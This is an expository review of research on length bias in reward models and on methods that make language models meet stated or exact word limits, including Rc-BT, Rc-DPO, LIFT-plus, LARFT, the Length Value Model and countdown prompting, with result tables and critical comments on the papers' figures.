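In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from existing answers to vary the wording of rules. Programs extract checkable properties from an answer, such as its word count, and several language models work the resulting rules into the prompt in natural language. Other models then write new answers, and a vote picks the best one. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on instruction-following tests after training on 30,000 such examples than after training on eight other public datasets in nearly every comparison.

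Rules that a program can check remained difficult, however. On the easiest level of the researchers' own test, the Llama version satisfied all such rules in 21% of prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.5%. Word limits are only one of these rules.

### When the reward checks only the rules

Reinforcement learning can train a model directly on a length rule, without preference pairs. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model whenever a program confirmed that its answer followed a rule. The model's accuracy on IFEval's length rules rose from 68.6% to 89.3%. In a separate comparison using the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval as a whole and DPO reached 79.7%.

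The range of numbers in the training prompts also mattered. The model did worse when the training and test ranges didn't overlap than when they matched. For the rule "at most N sentences", for example, the non-overlapping ranges were 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in testing. A wider training range that included the test range did about as well as a matching one, and often better. This suggests that anyone using LIFT should draw limits from a wider range than 50 to 300 words if the model also has to write long reports.

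However, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asked how much a flower shop should lower its prices to maximise profit and added several rules, including a minimum of 972 words and a list of required keywords. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

LIFT is less prone to this failure because most of its pairs still reflect human judgements of content. The length limit overrides the rater's choice in only 1,894 of the 9,154 pairs, about a fifth. The reward that Pyatkin and colleagues used had no component based on human judgements of content.

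Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a conventional reward model to the rule check. An answer that follows the rules earns an extra point if the reward model scores it above a threshold, and loses half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, while accuracy on IFEval fell from 92.2% to 86.1%, still five points above the starting model. Rewards for rule-following answers now depend partly on a learned model, so any length bias it has can affect the result again.

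## Teaching a reward model to tell requested length from quality

Cai and colleagues tried to remove length bias from the reward model by training it to judge content and requested length separately. Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), compares one answer under two prompts instead of two answers to one prompt. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

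### Reward models that hardly use the prompt

The researchers first checked how much ordinary reward models depend on the prompt. They built reward models from six small language models using OpenAssistant, the dataset also used for LIFT, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They tested each reward model with the real prompts, with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and with prompts taken from other pairs.

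| Starting model | Accuracy, real prompt | Accuracy, blank prompt | Accuracy, swapped prompt | Same choice after blanking | Same choice after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.9% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 89.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 62.2% | 60.6% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
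| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.3% | 60.1% | 61.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 88.6% | 87.3% |

With the prompt blanked, five of the six models became more accurate, and all six kept the same preference in more than 85% of cases. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right for 59.78% of the test set, and three of the six models did worse than that with the real prompt.

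A careful answer can look better than a careless one even to someone who hasn't seen the question, so insensitivity to the prompt doesn't prove a length bias. The breakdown by length is stronger evidence. The three Instruct models chose correctly 88% to 96% of the time when the preferred answer was at least 100 words longer than the rejected one, but only 9% to 18% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter.

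Cai and colleagues then built two tests in which favouring length doesn't help. For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote both answers in each pair without changing their meaning, once making the rejected answer longer and once making it shorter. Twenty volunteers judged ten pairs each, ignoring length, and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. Ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%.

The length test pairs two rewrites of the same preferred answer and states a limit that only one of them meets. Ordinary reward models scored between 49% and 53%, no better than chance. A model that ignored the limit and always chose the longer answer would score about 50% if the test had as many minimum lengths as maximum lengths. The low scores therefore show only that the models don't use the limit, and they may still be able to detect length.

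### LIFT with minimum lengths

The obvious fix was to add stated length limits to the preference pairs, as LIFT does. Cai and colleagues extended LIFT with minimums ("using N words or more") and called the result LIFT-plus. To see what reward models learn from such data, they trained them on the ordinary pairs plus one of three sets of pairs in which only one answer met the limit. That was the answer the rater had rejected in the first set and the one the rater had preferred in the second. The third set was like the second, but the rest of the prompt was blank.

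Models trained on each of the three sets passed the length test, scoring between 85% and 95%. The table shows their scores on the quality test.

| Starting model | Ordinary pairs only | Limit reverses the choice | Limit agrees with the choice | Limit agrees, prompt blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
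| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 58.0% |

The researchers conclude that this kind of data makes a reward model better at obeying length limits but worse at judging quality. Their training curves fit this account, as accuracy on the length test rose quickly, while accuracy on the quality test rose slowly and began to fall once length accuracy had peaked. The final scores support the conclusion less clearly, because quality accuracy fell in only six of the twelve cases, and all three sets improved it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

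A reward model can get every one of these pairs right while ignoring the number in the limit. Only one answer meets each limit, so the shorter answer always wins under "or less" and the longer one always wins under "or more". The length test has the same weakness, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model has compared an answer's length with the limit. The original LIFT data make the number matter by also including limits that both answers meet.

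### One answer and two prompts

Rc-BT holds the answer fixed and varies the prompt. Suppose again that a rater preferred a 180-word answer about Coco Gauff to a 90-word one. Each answer now gives a pair of its own:

| Answer | Prompt that should score higher | Prompt that should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words, preferred by the rater | The request alone | The request with "130 words or less" |
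| 90 words, rejected by the rater | The request with "130 words or less" | The request alone |

The 180-word answer breaks the limit, so it fits the request better when no limit is stated. The 90-word answer meets the limit, so the researchers treat it as a better answer when the limit is stated. This second rule is partly a convention, because a reader who sets no limit may be just as satisfied with 90 words.

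The researchers apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the two prompts. Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $x_1$ the prompt with a limit that the preferred answer $y_w$ breaks, and $x_2$ the prompt with a limit that the rejected answer $y_l$ meets. Then

$$P(x \succ x_1 \mid y_w) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_w)} + e^{r(x_1,\,y_w)}}, \qquad P(x_2 \succ x \mid y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x_2,\,y_l)}}{e^{r(x_2,\,y_l)} + e^{r(x,\,y_l)}}$$

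Training makes both outcomes as probable as possible, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x_1,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_w)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_l) - r(x_2,\,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the comparisons for rejected answers count relative to those for preferred answers. In an experiment that varied the amount of data instead, the researchers kept all the comparisons for preferred answers and gradually added those for rejected ones. Accuracy on the length test rose quickly until they had added about 30% of them and then more slowly, while accuracy on the quality test rose gradually throughout.

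### How a signal about quality survives

Both scores in each comparison belong to the same answer. If a reward model adds a bonus $b(y)$ for a long answer, the bonus cancels:

$$\left[r(x, y) + b(y)\right] - \left[r(x_1, y) + b(y)\right] = r(x, y) - r(x_1, y)$$

These comparisons therefore can't teach a reward model to prefer long answers. But anything else that depends on the answer alone, such as clear writing, also cancels. If Rc-BT used only these comparisons, the reward model would learn little about which of two answers is better.

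Cai and colleagues keep that information by also training on the ordinary preference pairs. The new comparisons push scores in the same direction as the ordinary ones, because the loss falls when the preferred answer scores higher or the rejected answer scores lower under the plain prompt.

That push can't be the main benefit, though. Adding comparisons for only the preferred or only the rejected answers left accuracy between 50% and 59% on the quality test, about the same as for ordinary reward models or worse, and between 33% and 46% on the length test. With comparisons added for only the preferred answers, the reward model learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if the answer met it.

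The two sets may work together because they make the reward model use the prompt, which the ordinary models hardly did. A model that ignores the prompt gives both sides of every comparison the same score, so each term of the loss stays at $\log 2$ (times $\lambda$ for the second). With both sets present, the model also can't do well by always rewarding or always penalising a limit. This explains how it learns to judge whether a response obeys a limit. It is less clear why it also becomes better at judging content, since the limit is the only part of the prompt that differs within a comparison.

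### The version for DPO

In ordinary DPO, the language model chooses an answer for a given prompt. To derive a response-conditioned version, Rc-DPO, Cai and colleagues imagine a model that chooses a prompt for a given answer, again with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best such model has a known form:

$$\pi(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_0(x \mid y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(y)}$$

Solving for $r$ and subtracting the scores of two prompts removes $Z(y)$, because both prompts have the same answer. A language model doesn't directly give the probability of a prompt given an answer, but Bayes' rule turns it into $\pi(x, y)/\pi(y)$, and $\pi(y)$ cancels in the same way. With $q(x,y) = \pi_\theta(x,y)/\pi_0(x,y)$, the loss is

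$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{q(x_1, y_w)}{q(x, y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{q(x, y_l)}{q(x_2, y_l)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This version has no weight $\lambda$, so both sets of comparisons count equally. Ordinary DPO uses the probability of the answer given the prompt, whereas $\pi(x,y)$ also includes the probability of the prompt. A model could therefore lower part of the loss by assigning less probability to the sentence that states the limit, without improving its answers. The other part of the loss pushes that probability up, so the effect should partly cancel.

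### Accuracy of the reward models

The table compares Rc-BT with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, and with LIFT-plus.

| Starting model | Quality test, ordinary | Quality test, ODIN | Quality test, Rc-BT | Length test, ordinary | Length test, LIFT-plus | Length test, Rc-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 52.4% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
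| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 52.2% | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% | 51.9% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 49.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Rc-BT gained 10 to 17 points over the ordinary reward model on the quality test and did about as well as LIFT-plus on the length test. But the researchers may have scored Rc-BT and ODIN on different versions of the quality test, so their scores on it may not be comparable. All six ODIN scores match a whole number out of 376 (254/376 = 67.55%), while five of the six Rc-BT scores fit a total of 312 and not 376 (226/312 = 72.44%).

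In two further experiments, every score fits a total of 312. With reward models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rc-BT led the ordinary model by 9 points for the Base version and 14 for the Instruct version, and ODIN by 6 and 2 points. The gains were smaller when the training pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of rated conversations:

| Starting model (trained on HH-RLHF) | Quality test, ordinary | Quality test, LIFT-plus | Quality test, ODIN | Quality test, Rc-BT |
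|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 58.7% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.1% | 58.3% | 64.1% | 69.2% |

Rc-BT's lead over ODIN on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is one pair out of 312. The evidence against LIFT-plus is stronger here than in the earlier experiment, since its quality accuracy fell below the ordinary model's in all three cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where LIFT-plus beat the ordinary model by 11 points on quality but scored only 68% on length, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

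Two other checks address the shortcut that the length test allows. In the first, the researchers took answer pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter and raised the stated maximum length in eight steps, from below the shorter answer's length to above the longer one's. The gap between the two scores should widen when only the preferred answer fits, then return to its original size once both fit. It did so under Rc-BT, but under LIFT-plus it stayed too large or too small. In the second check, the researchers rewrote preferred answers at three lengths. Scores from ordinary and LIFT-plus reward models rose with length, ODIN's fluctuated, and Rc-BT's stayed nearly level.

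The idea also worked for a bias unrelated to length. On multiple-choice questions with formatting rules, Rc-BT raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over an ordinary reward model across three models, while a method similar to LIFT lowered it slightly.

### Language models trained with Rc-DPO

Cai and colleagues trained four language models with each method and asked GPT-4o to compare each model's AlpacaEval answers with its answers before DPO. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that training made a model worse. The table gives the win rate and average word count when the prompt stated no length. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty per token.

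| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 33.5%, 517 words | 31.7%, 184 words | 40.4%, 583 words | 45.4%, 208 words |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4%, 261 words | 25.7%, 196 words | 34.2%, 235 words | 44.6%, 228 words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 46.3%, 436 words | 40.2%, 158 words | 49.1%, 466 words | 58.1%, 202 words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5%, 248 words | 47.9%, 154 words | 42.6%, 216 words | 64.3%, 205 words |

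Rc-DPO had the highest win rate for every model. Length bias in GPT-4o's judgments is unlikely to explain this, since Rc-DPO's answers were shorter than those from ordinary DPO. R-DPO was a weak competitor on the two Base models, where it made answers longer instead of shorter.

The researchers then added the word limits from AlpacaEval-LI, which average 180 words. In this comparison, an answer over the limit doesn't automatically lose, so the win rates aren't comparable with those Meta's researchers reported.

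| Starting model | Method | Within the limit | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Ordinary DPO | 5.7% | 544 | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LIFT-plus | 86.8% | 107 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Rc-DPO | 82.0% | 177 | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary DPO | 89.7% | 137 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 100% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 100% | 108 | 50.8% |
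| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Ordinary DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Rc-DPO | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary DPO | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 100% | 90 | 64.7% |

The LIFT-plus models stayed within the limits by writing very short responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged seven words when the prompt allowed about 180. Cai and colleagues call this a "short bias", which one would expect from a model that responds to "or less" but not to the number.

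Adding limits to preference pairs doesn't seem to cause the failure by itself, because the original LIFT caused no such collapse in the similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meta's researchers used win rates to decide when to stop training, while Cai and colleagues trained for a fixed five epochs (passes through the data). Either the different stopping rule or the added minimums could explain the difference, so the LIFT-plus results are weak evidence against LIFT.

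Minimum lengths were an easier test because the researchers kept the same numbers, changing "or less" to "or more", and ordinary DPO models already met 84% to nearly 100% of these minimums. LIFT-plus met nearly all of them but won only 6% to 34% of comparisons, and its two Base models averaged 550 and 664 words. Rc-DPO won 45% to 60%, although R-DPO beat it on Llama-3.1-8B-Base, 47.8% to 45.6%.

### Effect on default length

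On prompts without a stated length, Rc-DPO gave shorter answers than ordinary DPO, by 60% and 54% for the two Base models and by 13% and 17% for the Instruct models. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct against reward models of two sizes. Its answers averaged 671 and 597 words with the ordinary reward models, 343 and 336 with ODIN, and 308 and 277 with Rc-BT. Rc-BT also had the highest win rates, 44% and 49%.

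For reinforcement learning, the cause is fairly clear, because extra words no longer raise the reward model's score much. The DPO result is harder to explain, because none of the added comparisons favours a short answer to a prompt without a length limit, and the training data still includes the ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer is usually preferred. LIFT-plus shortened default answers more than Rc-DPO did, so part of the effect may come from training on many prompts with length limits. But Meta's LIFT models showed no consistent change.

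Shorter default answers aren't necessarily closer to what users want. GPT-4o preferred them, but it judged only which answer was better, without knowing the reader's situation. Rc-BT uses a length limit when the prompt states one and otherwise tries to judge content regardless of length. It can't tell when a particular request with no stated limit calls for a long answer.

### Criticism and rival methods

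No one seems to have independently replicated Rc-BT yet. All the published experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The added data roughly double the number of training pairs. Cai and colleagues also report in their conference slides that Rc-BT is more accurate than R-DA, another method for reducing length bias.

GPT-4o both wrote the answers in the quality test and checked that their meaning had not changed, so the test depends heavily on one model. The school mathematics test from Fein and colleagues would be a useful addition because it could show whether Rc-BT overcorrects and scores a long correct solution below a short wrong one. Scores were nearly equal across three rewrites of a good answer, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out overcorrection.

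In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) trained the reward model on pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. They report less length bias and more concise answers from the trained language model. Unlike Rc-BT, this method directly trains the reward model not to treat extra length alone as an improvement, but it doesn't train it to apply a stated limit.

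Other researchers question whether a reward model should ignore length when the prompt states none. Zhao and colleagues, from the same research group as Cai, acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers, for example in summaries and replies to open questions, and that the correlation between preference and length may be real. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) argues that different requests call for different lengths, and that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting this. Its method adjusts the influence of length to each request, so the reward model has to infer the wanted length when the user doesn't state it.

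## Methods for hitting an exact length

A model can meet a 200-word limit with many different lengths, but an exact count allows only one. Three recent methods try to hit an exact count. *LARFT* trains the model, *Length Value Model* adds a second model that steers the first as it writes, and Xie and Lee use a prompt that makes the model number its words.

### Why an exact count is hard

A language model writes one token at a time, can't revise earlier text, and stops when it produces a special end token. To finish on exactly the 200th word, it has to track the word count while writing in tokens, which often cover only part of a word, and start wrapping up the content well before the end. The standard architecture has no built-in counter, as Xie and Lee point out, so the model has to work out the count from the text so far.

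*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* splits the task into recognising words, counting them, planning how many words each part gets, and fitting the text to the target. Counting caused the most error and planning the least. When the researchers asked four models to divide a word budget among the parts of an answer, their planned totals nearly matched the target. Counting more often reduced the counting error but disrupted the writing, and models that wrote out a count every few words tended to stop too early.

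### Knowing the length and acting on it

A model could miss an exact count because it lacks information about how long its output is or because it fails to use that information. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) tested three small models by giving them their own summaries and asking how long each one was. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. Llama-3.1-8B estimated words better than tokens, and it also hit word targets more often than token targets.

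The researchers then paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the running total from an external counter. With Qwen3-8B, the share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6.1% to 47.5%, and a judge's quality score barely changed (4.95 to 4.93). The missing count therefore explains much of the failure, but more than half of the summaries still missed by more than ten words even with the correct count inserted. On open questions with token targets, the inserted counts lowered quality from 7.83 to 6.78. Fine-tuning on answers that contained such counts raised it to 8.01.

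Models carry some information about length internally. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how a model places line breaks in fixed-width text. Some of its internal features track position in the current line by adding up token lengths, and others track the line width. The model combines the two to estimate how many characters remain in the line.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, improved this kind of internal count in Llama-3.1-8B without training the model on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training directly on line breaks reduced it to 4.6, so the indirect method achieved about 70% of that improvement. The better count may not fully explain the gain. In a parallel experiment on calendar arithmetic, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved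 internal representation into the original model raised it to just 37.3%, so the training must also have changed something else in the model.

Models also seem to encode a rough estimate of an answer's length before they start writing it. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) estimated this length from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the estimate was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the typical length. Pushing the internal state along the direction that encodes length changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. It is unclear whether the model uses this estimate without such intervention, and an error of 42 tokens is too large for hitting an exact length.

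### LARFT: rewarding the count and practising it

LARFT (length-aware reinforcement fine-tuning) trains a model to hit a target length and to count its own words at the same time. Its researchers combine the two tasks because, they argue, models lack an internal concept of length and rewarding the right length teaches it inefficiently.

The training prompts come from about 1.5 million examples with answers by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers removed code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and other tasks that don't suit a flexible length. Language models then rewrote each remaining prompt to ask for exactly as many words as its existing answer contained. The final set has 8,732 prompts with targets from 10 to 4,000 words, nearly two-thirds of them at 500 or below.

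For each prompt, the model writes four answers. Each one earns a reward $R_i$, which is again 1 minus its error as a fraction of the target, with a minimum of zero. Training then compares the four rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the advantage is relative to the other answers, a poor answer can still have a positive one. If the target is 200 words and the four answers have 20, 30, 40 and 60 words, their rewards are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. Training then reinforces the 60-word answer, although it is 140 words short.

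The counting exercise makes better use of such failures. It shows the model its own answer and asks how many words it contains. The program already has the correct number, so even an answer that badly missed its target gives a correct example for counting. The full objective adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

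The weight $\lambda_t$ falls from 0.01 at the first training step to zero at the last, so the model is trained to count mainly at the start. Without this schedule, Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench Length Score (where 100 is perfect) dropped from 80.6 to 73.4.

The researchers also tested counting practice followed by training with the length reward. Counting practice alone hardly changed how well models hit a target. The Length Score went from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. But after training with the length reward, these models scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. Doing both at once added another 3 points. Counting practice therefore helped mainly when training also rewarded hitting the target.

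| Model | Length Score before | Length reward only | LARFT | Quality of long answers, before → LARFT | School mathematics, before → LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 → 73.6 | 76.2% → 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 → 82.1 | 83.7% → 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 48.9 → 54.8 | 77.3% → 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 62.9 → 62.4 | 82.5% → 74.5% |

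These are large gains, but the answers are still not exact. Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the four models after training, missed its target by 10.8% on average, or about 22 words at a target of 200.

The quality of the long answers, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, rose for three of the four models. The clearest loss was in school mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B dropped eight points. The paper describes the losses on general tests as negligible and gives 2.02 points as the largest, which its own results contradict. Training with the length reward alone caused a similar drop in mathematics (to 74.2%), so the counting exercise is probably not the cause. The exercise seems to have limited the loss on a test of general instruction-following, where the same model fell from 85.9% to 73.4% with the reward alone and to 81.4% with LARFT.

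### The Length Value Model: predicting what is left

The Length Value Model leaves the writing model unchanged. A second, smaller model reads along and predicts at every token how much of the answer remains. It doesn't predict the number of remaining tokens directly but a value between −1 and 0:

$$G_t = -\left(1 - \gamma^{\,L-t}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the final length in tokens, $t$ is the number of tokens written so far, and $\gamma$ is a constant just below 1. The formula amounts to a small penalty for every token still to come, with later tokens counting less. With $\gamma = 0.997$, which the researchers used for the Qwen2.5 models, the values are:

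| Tokens remaining | 20 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.95 | −0.998 |

The scale separates short remainders clearly and compresses long ones, keeping the training targets in a narrow range even though answers vary from a few tokens to more than 32,000.

Training needs no human labels. The researchers take prompts from coding, mathematics and chat collections and have the writing model produce up to 16 answers to each. Once an answer is complete, they can count how many tokens remained at every earlier position. The second model learns to predict these counts by minimising the squared error.

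To hit an exact length, the system takes the 15 or so most likely next tokens at each step. For each one, it predicts a value that corresponds to the number of tokens left, then picks the token whose value is closest to the target. For example, if 100 tokens remain, the target value is −0.26. If the prediction is −0.20 for a full stop (about 74 tokens left), −0.27 for a comma (about 105) and −0.45 for the word "because" (about 200), the system picks the comma. The system uses the writing model's probabilities only to choose the candidates.

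The researchers compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens:

| Method | Passes through the model | Length Score | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length stated in the prompt | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Countdown prompt of Xie and Lee | 1 | 28.8 | 141% |
| Length Value Model | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Running totals inserted, as in Xiao and colleagues | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
| Repeated revision, as in Gu and colleagues | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
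| Repeated revision with the Length Value Model | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 in its reasoning mode, the best of the closed models tested, scored 53.2 with a plain instruction. The Length Value Model did better with a much weaker writing model, but it missed the target length by 44% on average, so some answers were still far off. It works best when combined with revision.

The researchers did not measure the quality of answers written to an exact length, which is an important gap because the method overrides the writing model's choice of words. They measured accuracy only for a gentler version that shortens answers without a fixed target. This version multiplies each candidate's probability $p(x)$ by a factor that depends on its predicted value $v(x)$:

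$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\kappa v(x)}$$

A larger positive $\kappa$ favours tokens that lead to shorter answers. The paper gives $\kappa$ a negative sign, which in the same formula would favour longer answers, so one of the paper's signs is presumably a mistake.

With this steering, Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.5% of 500 competition mathematics problems using an average of 317 tokens. It solved 39.7% using 333 tokens when the prompt instead stated a token budget and the software enforced it. Shortening responses still reduces accuracy. On a harder mathematics competition, Qwen3-30B solved 60.0% of problems with an average of 6,595 tokens and 54.2% with 5,611.

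The method also made writing 4.6 times slower when it consulted the second model at every token, and 1.9 times slower when it did so only where the writing model was uncertain. It needs access to the writing model's token probabilities, so users of most closed chatbots can't apply it themselves.

### Counting down in the answer

Xie and Lee avoid both training and a second model by putting the count in the text. They prompt the model to write a number before each word, counting down from the target length and stopping at zero. A five-word answer might read "(5) Tennis (4) rewards (3) speed (2) and (1) patience (0)". A program then deletes the numbers. The model only has to continue the countdown, without working out how many words it has written. The prompt also includes a correct example and typical mistakes, such as skipping a number or writing numbers without words.

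The table shows the results for all 11 models on the exact-count version of MT-Bench-LI. Xie and Lee chose o4-mini as the judge, partly because it counts words well, so it also graded its own answers.

| Model | Exact count, plain → countdown | Average miss in words, plain → countdown | Quality, plain → countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% → 80.6% | 3 → 29 | 4.63 → 4.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% → 74.9% | 10 → 3 | 4.84 → 4.06 |
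| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% → 73.7% | 15 → 8 | 5.73 → 5.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% → 69.1% | 20 → 43 | 4.01 → 4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% → 63.4% | 11 → 2 | 5.24 → 5.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0% → 51.4% | 25 → 52 | 3.16 → 3.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% → 40.6% | 23 → 464 | 3.65 → 3.98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.3% → 33.1% | 14 → 7 | 5.36 → 4.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.1% → 32.0% | 17 → 54 | 4.61 → 4.38 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.3% → 30.3% | 27 → 51 | 4.73 → 3.92 |
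| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% → no result | 45 → no result | 4.93 → no result |

The countdown raised the share of exact answers for all ten models with a result. But for six of them the average error in length grew, because the answers that missed the target missed it by much more. Xie and Lee found that o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers, and that GPT-4o-mini sometimes ignored the countdown and wrote as usual.

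The abstract reports more than 95% exact-length answers for GPT-4.1 on this benchmark, but the detailed results give 74.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 94.2% on an easier task, writing text on any topic at lengths from 1 to 1,000 words. On LIFEBench, where targets run to 8,192 words, it hit the exact count 39.1% of the time, up from 4.5%.

Quality fell for six models and rose for four. The GPT-4.1 family lost the most, about 0.8 to 1.2 points out of ten. Xie and Lee recovered the loss for GPT-4.1 by having the model write a draft without counting, then rewrite it with the countdown in the same reply. With this method, 66.9% of answers had the exact length, and the quality score was 5.33, compared with 4.84 for a plain instruction. The gain fits the earlier finding that constant counting disturbs the writing, since the model decides on the content before it starts to count.

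The countdown at least doubles the text the model has to write. It also did slightly worse than a plain instruction in the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, where researchers adapted it to count tokens instead of words. A possible compromise is to rewrite a draft with fewer markers. The method in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* inserts correct counts more often towards the end, for example after 100, 150 and 175 words of a 200-word text. The paper reports an average length error of 5.6%, with quality at least as good as ordinary planning and writing. Xiao and colleagues found lower quality when they rebuilt the method, although their version may have differed.

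### Counting words and judging content

LARFT's reward uses only a word count and a target, so it can't reflect a rater's preferences about length. The Length Value Model also learns from counts, and it learns how long answers tend to be rather than how long they should be. But a reward based on counts ignores content, as does the rule check that Pyatkin and colleagues used. LARFT discards very repetitive answers and lightly penalises drift from the starting model, but neither measure checks whether an answer is correct.

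A learned reward can judge content, but it may also favour length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares learned rewards with rewards from a program that verifies answers. On AlpacaEval, the base model's responses averaged 668 tokens. Models trained with the verifier averaged 434 to 440 tokens, while those trained with a learned reward averaged from 400 tokens after training on mathematics prompts to 729 after training on chat prompts.

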